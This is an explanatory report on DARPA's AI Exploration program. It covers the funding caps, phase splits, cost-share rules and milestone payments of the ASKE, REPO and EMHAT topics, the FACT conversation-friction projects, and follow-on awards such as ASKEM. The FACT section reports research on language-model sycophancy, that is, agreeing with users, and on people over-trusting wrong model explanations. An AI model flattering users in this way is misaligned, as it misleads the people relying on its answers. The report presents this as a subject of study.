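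Each topic notice sets its own split of time and money. The table compares ASKE, the 2018 topic on extracting scientific models from code and papers; REPO, the 2020 topic on old engineering files; and EMHAT, a later topic on simulating teams of people and AI systems. The EMHAT terms come from HigherGov's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024).

| Topic | Phase 1 | Phase 1 limit | Phase 2 | Phase 2 limit |
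|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASKE | 6 months | $300,000 | 12 months | $700,000 |
| REPO | 12 months | $600,000 | 6 months | $400,000 |
| EMHAT | 9 months | $600,000 | 9 months | $400,000 |

In ASKE, DARPA could stop after spending at most 30% of the money, compared with up to 60% in REPO and EMHAT. Stopping early saves money on bad ideas but leaves little time to show that good ones work. DARPA wanted ASKE teams to deliver their first code and final Phase 1 report by month 5.

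REPO's year-long Phase 1 was longer than expected under the 2018 rules. If proposals still expired after 365 days in 2020, one submitted on 7 October would have expired about two months before Phase 1 ended. Only a team whose agreement already included a priced option would have been protected from this.

### What the cap includes

The $1 million limit covers both phases together and includes any cost share. If the law requires the performer to pay a third of the cost, the government pays at most about $667,000 and the performer pays the other $333,000. A university that owes no cost share could receive the full $1 million for a project of the same size.

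A summary of the 2023 price template indicates that DARPA applied the one-third minimum to each phase separately, so a company couldn't leave its whole contribution to Phase 2, which might never happen. Under REPO's limits, a company that owed a cost share and bid the maximum would pay $200,000 in Phase 1 and about $133,000 in Phase 2.

DARPA also seems to have tightened the cap slightly to include cost share that a company volunteers. The 2018 rules counted cost share toward the limit "if required", and Intelligence Community News reprinted the same wording from a 2019 topic on brain-inspired computing. By REPO, the wording was "if required or if proposed". A company that volunteers $200,000 lowers the most DARPA can pay to $800,000, and can't use the money to build a $1.2 million project.

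An award of $1 million over 18 months comes to about $55,600 a month for salaries, overheads, equipment and travel. ASKE and REPO teams had to budget for three two-day meetings, two near Washington and one near San Francisco. The $1 million cap was the same in 2023 as in 2018, although US consumer prices had risen by about a fifth.

### Payment by milestone

DARPA calls its set payments for completed work "fixed payable milestones", and the 2018 rules allowed only these. In the defense department's guide to prototype OTs (DoD, 2017), a "fixed amount OT" is an agreement with a set total price and payments that don't depend on the performer's cost records.

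The performer therefore bears the cost of an overrun. If a milestone pays $150,000, a team that spends $180,000 has to find the other $30,000, while a team that spends $130,000 keeps the remaining $20,000. DARPA could agree to raise the price, but it has no obvious duty to, and a team that bid the full $1 million is already at the cap.

Ordinary federal contracts have a similar arrangement, called performance-based payments, but contractors must still track their costs. Strategic Institute (2019) calls this requirement illogical for fixed-price work and notes that agencies rarely use these payments.

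According to the department's 2018 guide, which Strategic Institute quotes, milestones provide the performer with cash during the project and let the government "verify achievements on the critical path to project success". These purposes can conflict in research, because a small team that pays its staff monthly wants frequent payments, but real advances rarely come every month.

Whether a team is paid can depend on how it and DARPA word each milestone. A team that promises to report how well its method works can meet the milestone even if the method fails, while one that promises a certain accuracy may do the same work and not be paid. Promising a report suits a feasibility study better, since DARPA wants to hear about failures too.

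### REPO from month 1 to month 18

Aircraft, satellites and jet turbines can stay in service for decades. By the time a part needs replacing, the engineers who designed it may have left, and their successors have to work from disorganised circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings, flowcharts and code. With REPO, DARPA wanted AI tools that could sort these files, work out what each drawing showed and link the ones that belonged together. For example, a tool might find a programmable chip on a circuit diagram and link it to the code that configures it and the test document for the finished board.

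The notice set seven milestones, but teams proposed the payment for each in a spreadsheet. The last column below illustrates what a team would receive at each milestone if it bid the maximum and spread each phase's money evenly over time.

| Month | What the team had to deliver or demonstrate | Illustrative payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written plan covering test cases, AI methods and training data | $50,000 |
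| 3 | A rough first pass that extracts some data from circuit diagrams | $100,000 |
| 6 | Software that identifies the main chips in a diagram | $150,000 |
| 9 | Reliable links between those chips and the related code | $150,000 |
| 12 | Automatic rebuilding of a design project, with a list of missing files | $150,000 |
| 15 | Use of the files' edit history, and recognition of common connectors such as USB | $200,000 |
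| 18 | Links to flowcharts and written reports, and a visual map of how the files relate | $200,000 |

The milestone schedule doesn't quite match DARPA's description of the phases. In the description, Phase 1 covers diagrams, flowcharts and written documents, and Phase 2 adds source code. In the schedule, source code comes in at month 9, but flowcharts and written documents don't come in until month 18. Because payment follows the milestones, a team that planned its work around the description could have had trouble getting paid. The schedule did let DARPA see whether a team could link diagrams to code, probably the hardest part, before deciding on Phase 2.

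The technical demands were broad for the money. DARPA wanted the tools to handle files from four circuit-design packages and six programming environments, with code in languages from C++ to Delphi, and to be easy to extend to others.

At every milestone after the first, the team also had to give DARPA remote access to its code repository, its data and the computers it used for training. It had to hand over all the source code needed to build and run the tools, "with no limitations". A university that already publishes its code might not mind, but a company whose tool depends on its own commercial software could find this the hardest term in the notice to accept. The general AIE rules make the government's license negotiable, but an individual topic notice can be much stricter. For ASKE, DARPA instead expected teams to release their work under open-source licenses unless the two sides agreed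 otherwise.

### FACT, a topic that followed AI Forward

DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) covers conversations between people and AI systems, a topic informed by the AI Forward workshops. Chatbots are so easy to use that people may accept their answers without thinking. DARPA wanted ways to slow a conversation down when the stakes are high, for instance by having the system state its assumptions and ask whether they are valid.

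Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters* (2023) describes an 18-month project in two phases. Teams would first develop algorithms and study their feasibility, then test a proof of concept in a military application. Proposals were due on 14 December 2023, and the 2023 rulebook's $1 million cap applied.

At least three teams have publicly described their FACT projects. *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (Krishnaswamy, 2024) announced a project led from Colorado State University with a partner at Brandeis University. The project aimed to make language models track what the people they talk to believe, so that the models would be less likely to accept a false premise. The announcement names five researchers at the two universities, so an AIE award could probably pay for only part of their time.

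Another team comes from the University of Southern California, the University of Maryland and the University of Sydney. Maryland's project page lists four papers from 2024 and 2025, three of them about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. In one, the researchers adapted Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, to advise human players. Over about a dozen games, some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. In another, software spotted deceptive messages much better when the researchers gave it information about what the sender stood to gain.

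The fourth paper is the most directly relevant to FACT's concern. In its experiments, people checked facts much faster with explanations from a language model than with search results, and with similar accuracy overall. But when the model was wrong, people trusted it too much and did worse than the baseline. The paper came out in 2024, the year Krishnaswamy announced an award, so much of the work may have predated FACT funding.

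The third project, BECAREFUL, has produced papers on over-reliance and on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. One of them, *A Taxonomy for Positive Friction*, proposes that AI systems pause, ask questions or reveal assumptions at well-chosen moments. The paper presents the benefits of doing so as a hypothesis.

FACT teams wrote these papers, and some directly address the problem DARPA posed. DARPA hoped the methods would be used in military planning, but the papers don't establish that anyone has done so.

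### What can follow an award

If a team finishes Phase 2 with a promising prototype complete or within reach, DARPA can add tasks and money to the same agreement. The 2018 rules limit funding for the two phases to $1 million but set no separate limit for this extra work, so a successful team could probably receive more than $1 million without applying again.

The government can also award a production contract without a new competition. Under the U.S. Code, it must have chosen the team competitively, which AIE's open calls should satisfy. The team must have completed the whole prototype project, and the original agreement must provide for follow-on production. A team that hopes to sell to the military should check for that clause before it signs. *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, part of the department's purchasing rules, requires a contracting officer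 to have proof of the clause later.

For production deals above $100 million, the U.S. Code (2023) also requires a senior official to determine in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and to notify Congress. A later amendment to the U.S. Code lets the government split follow-on production into several awards. In 2018, though, DARPA had no follow-on purchases planned for AIE.

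A larger research program is a more natural next step, and ASKE is the best-documented case. DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021) reports that ASKE's tools extended an existing model of an epidemic 50 times faster than the best manual methods, and built a new model in another field eight times faster than current procedures. Both figures come from Joshua Elliott, the program manager who ran ASKE, and each seems to be based on a single modelling task, so they may not apply to other tasks.

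The ASKE tools had practical uses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software company Galois worked with government officials to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions, so that planners could judge which model best predicted demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. Researchers at Harvard Medical School used the tools to list candidate drugs for laboratory tests. DARPA reported positive early laboratory results for vitamin D and a compound called MDL-28170, though such results don't show that a drug works in patients.

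If ASKE kept to its planned dates, its 18 months ended around 1 May 2020, weeks into the pandemic. So at least some of the COVID-19 work probably came later, perhaps as extra tasks under the original agreements.

In December 2021, DARPA announced a successor to ASKE, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM), and it named the chosen teams the following September (DARPA, 2022). DARPA hopes ASKEM will achieve much more than ASKE did. According to DARPA's *ASKEM*, success would bring "a dramatic acceleration in scientific and engineering advances" and more reliable expert guidance in fast-changing situations.

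DARPA held a new open competition for ASKEM, so ASKE teams did not move into it automatically. Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project* reports that the competition drew 29 offers and that one winner, Uncharted Software, received $19.3 million, more than 19 times the AIE cap. A successor award can therefore be much larger than an AIE award, but an ASKE team whose award ended on schedule would have waited more than two years for one.

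Sometimes nothing visible follows an AIE award. DARPA's *REPO* marks the REPO topic as complete but lists no teams, results or successor. REPO may have failed, or it may have produced working tools that DARPA saw no reason to develop further.
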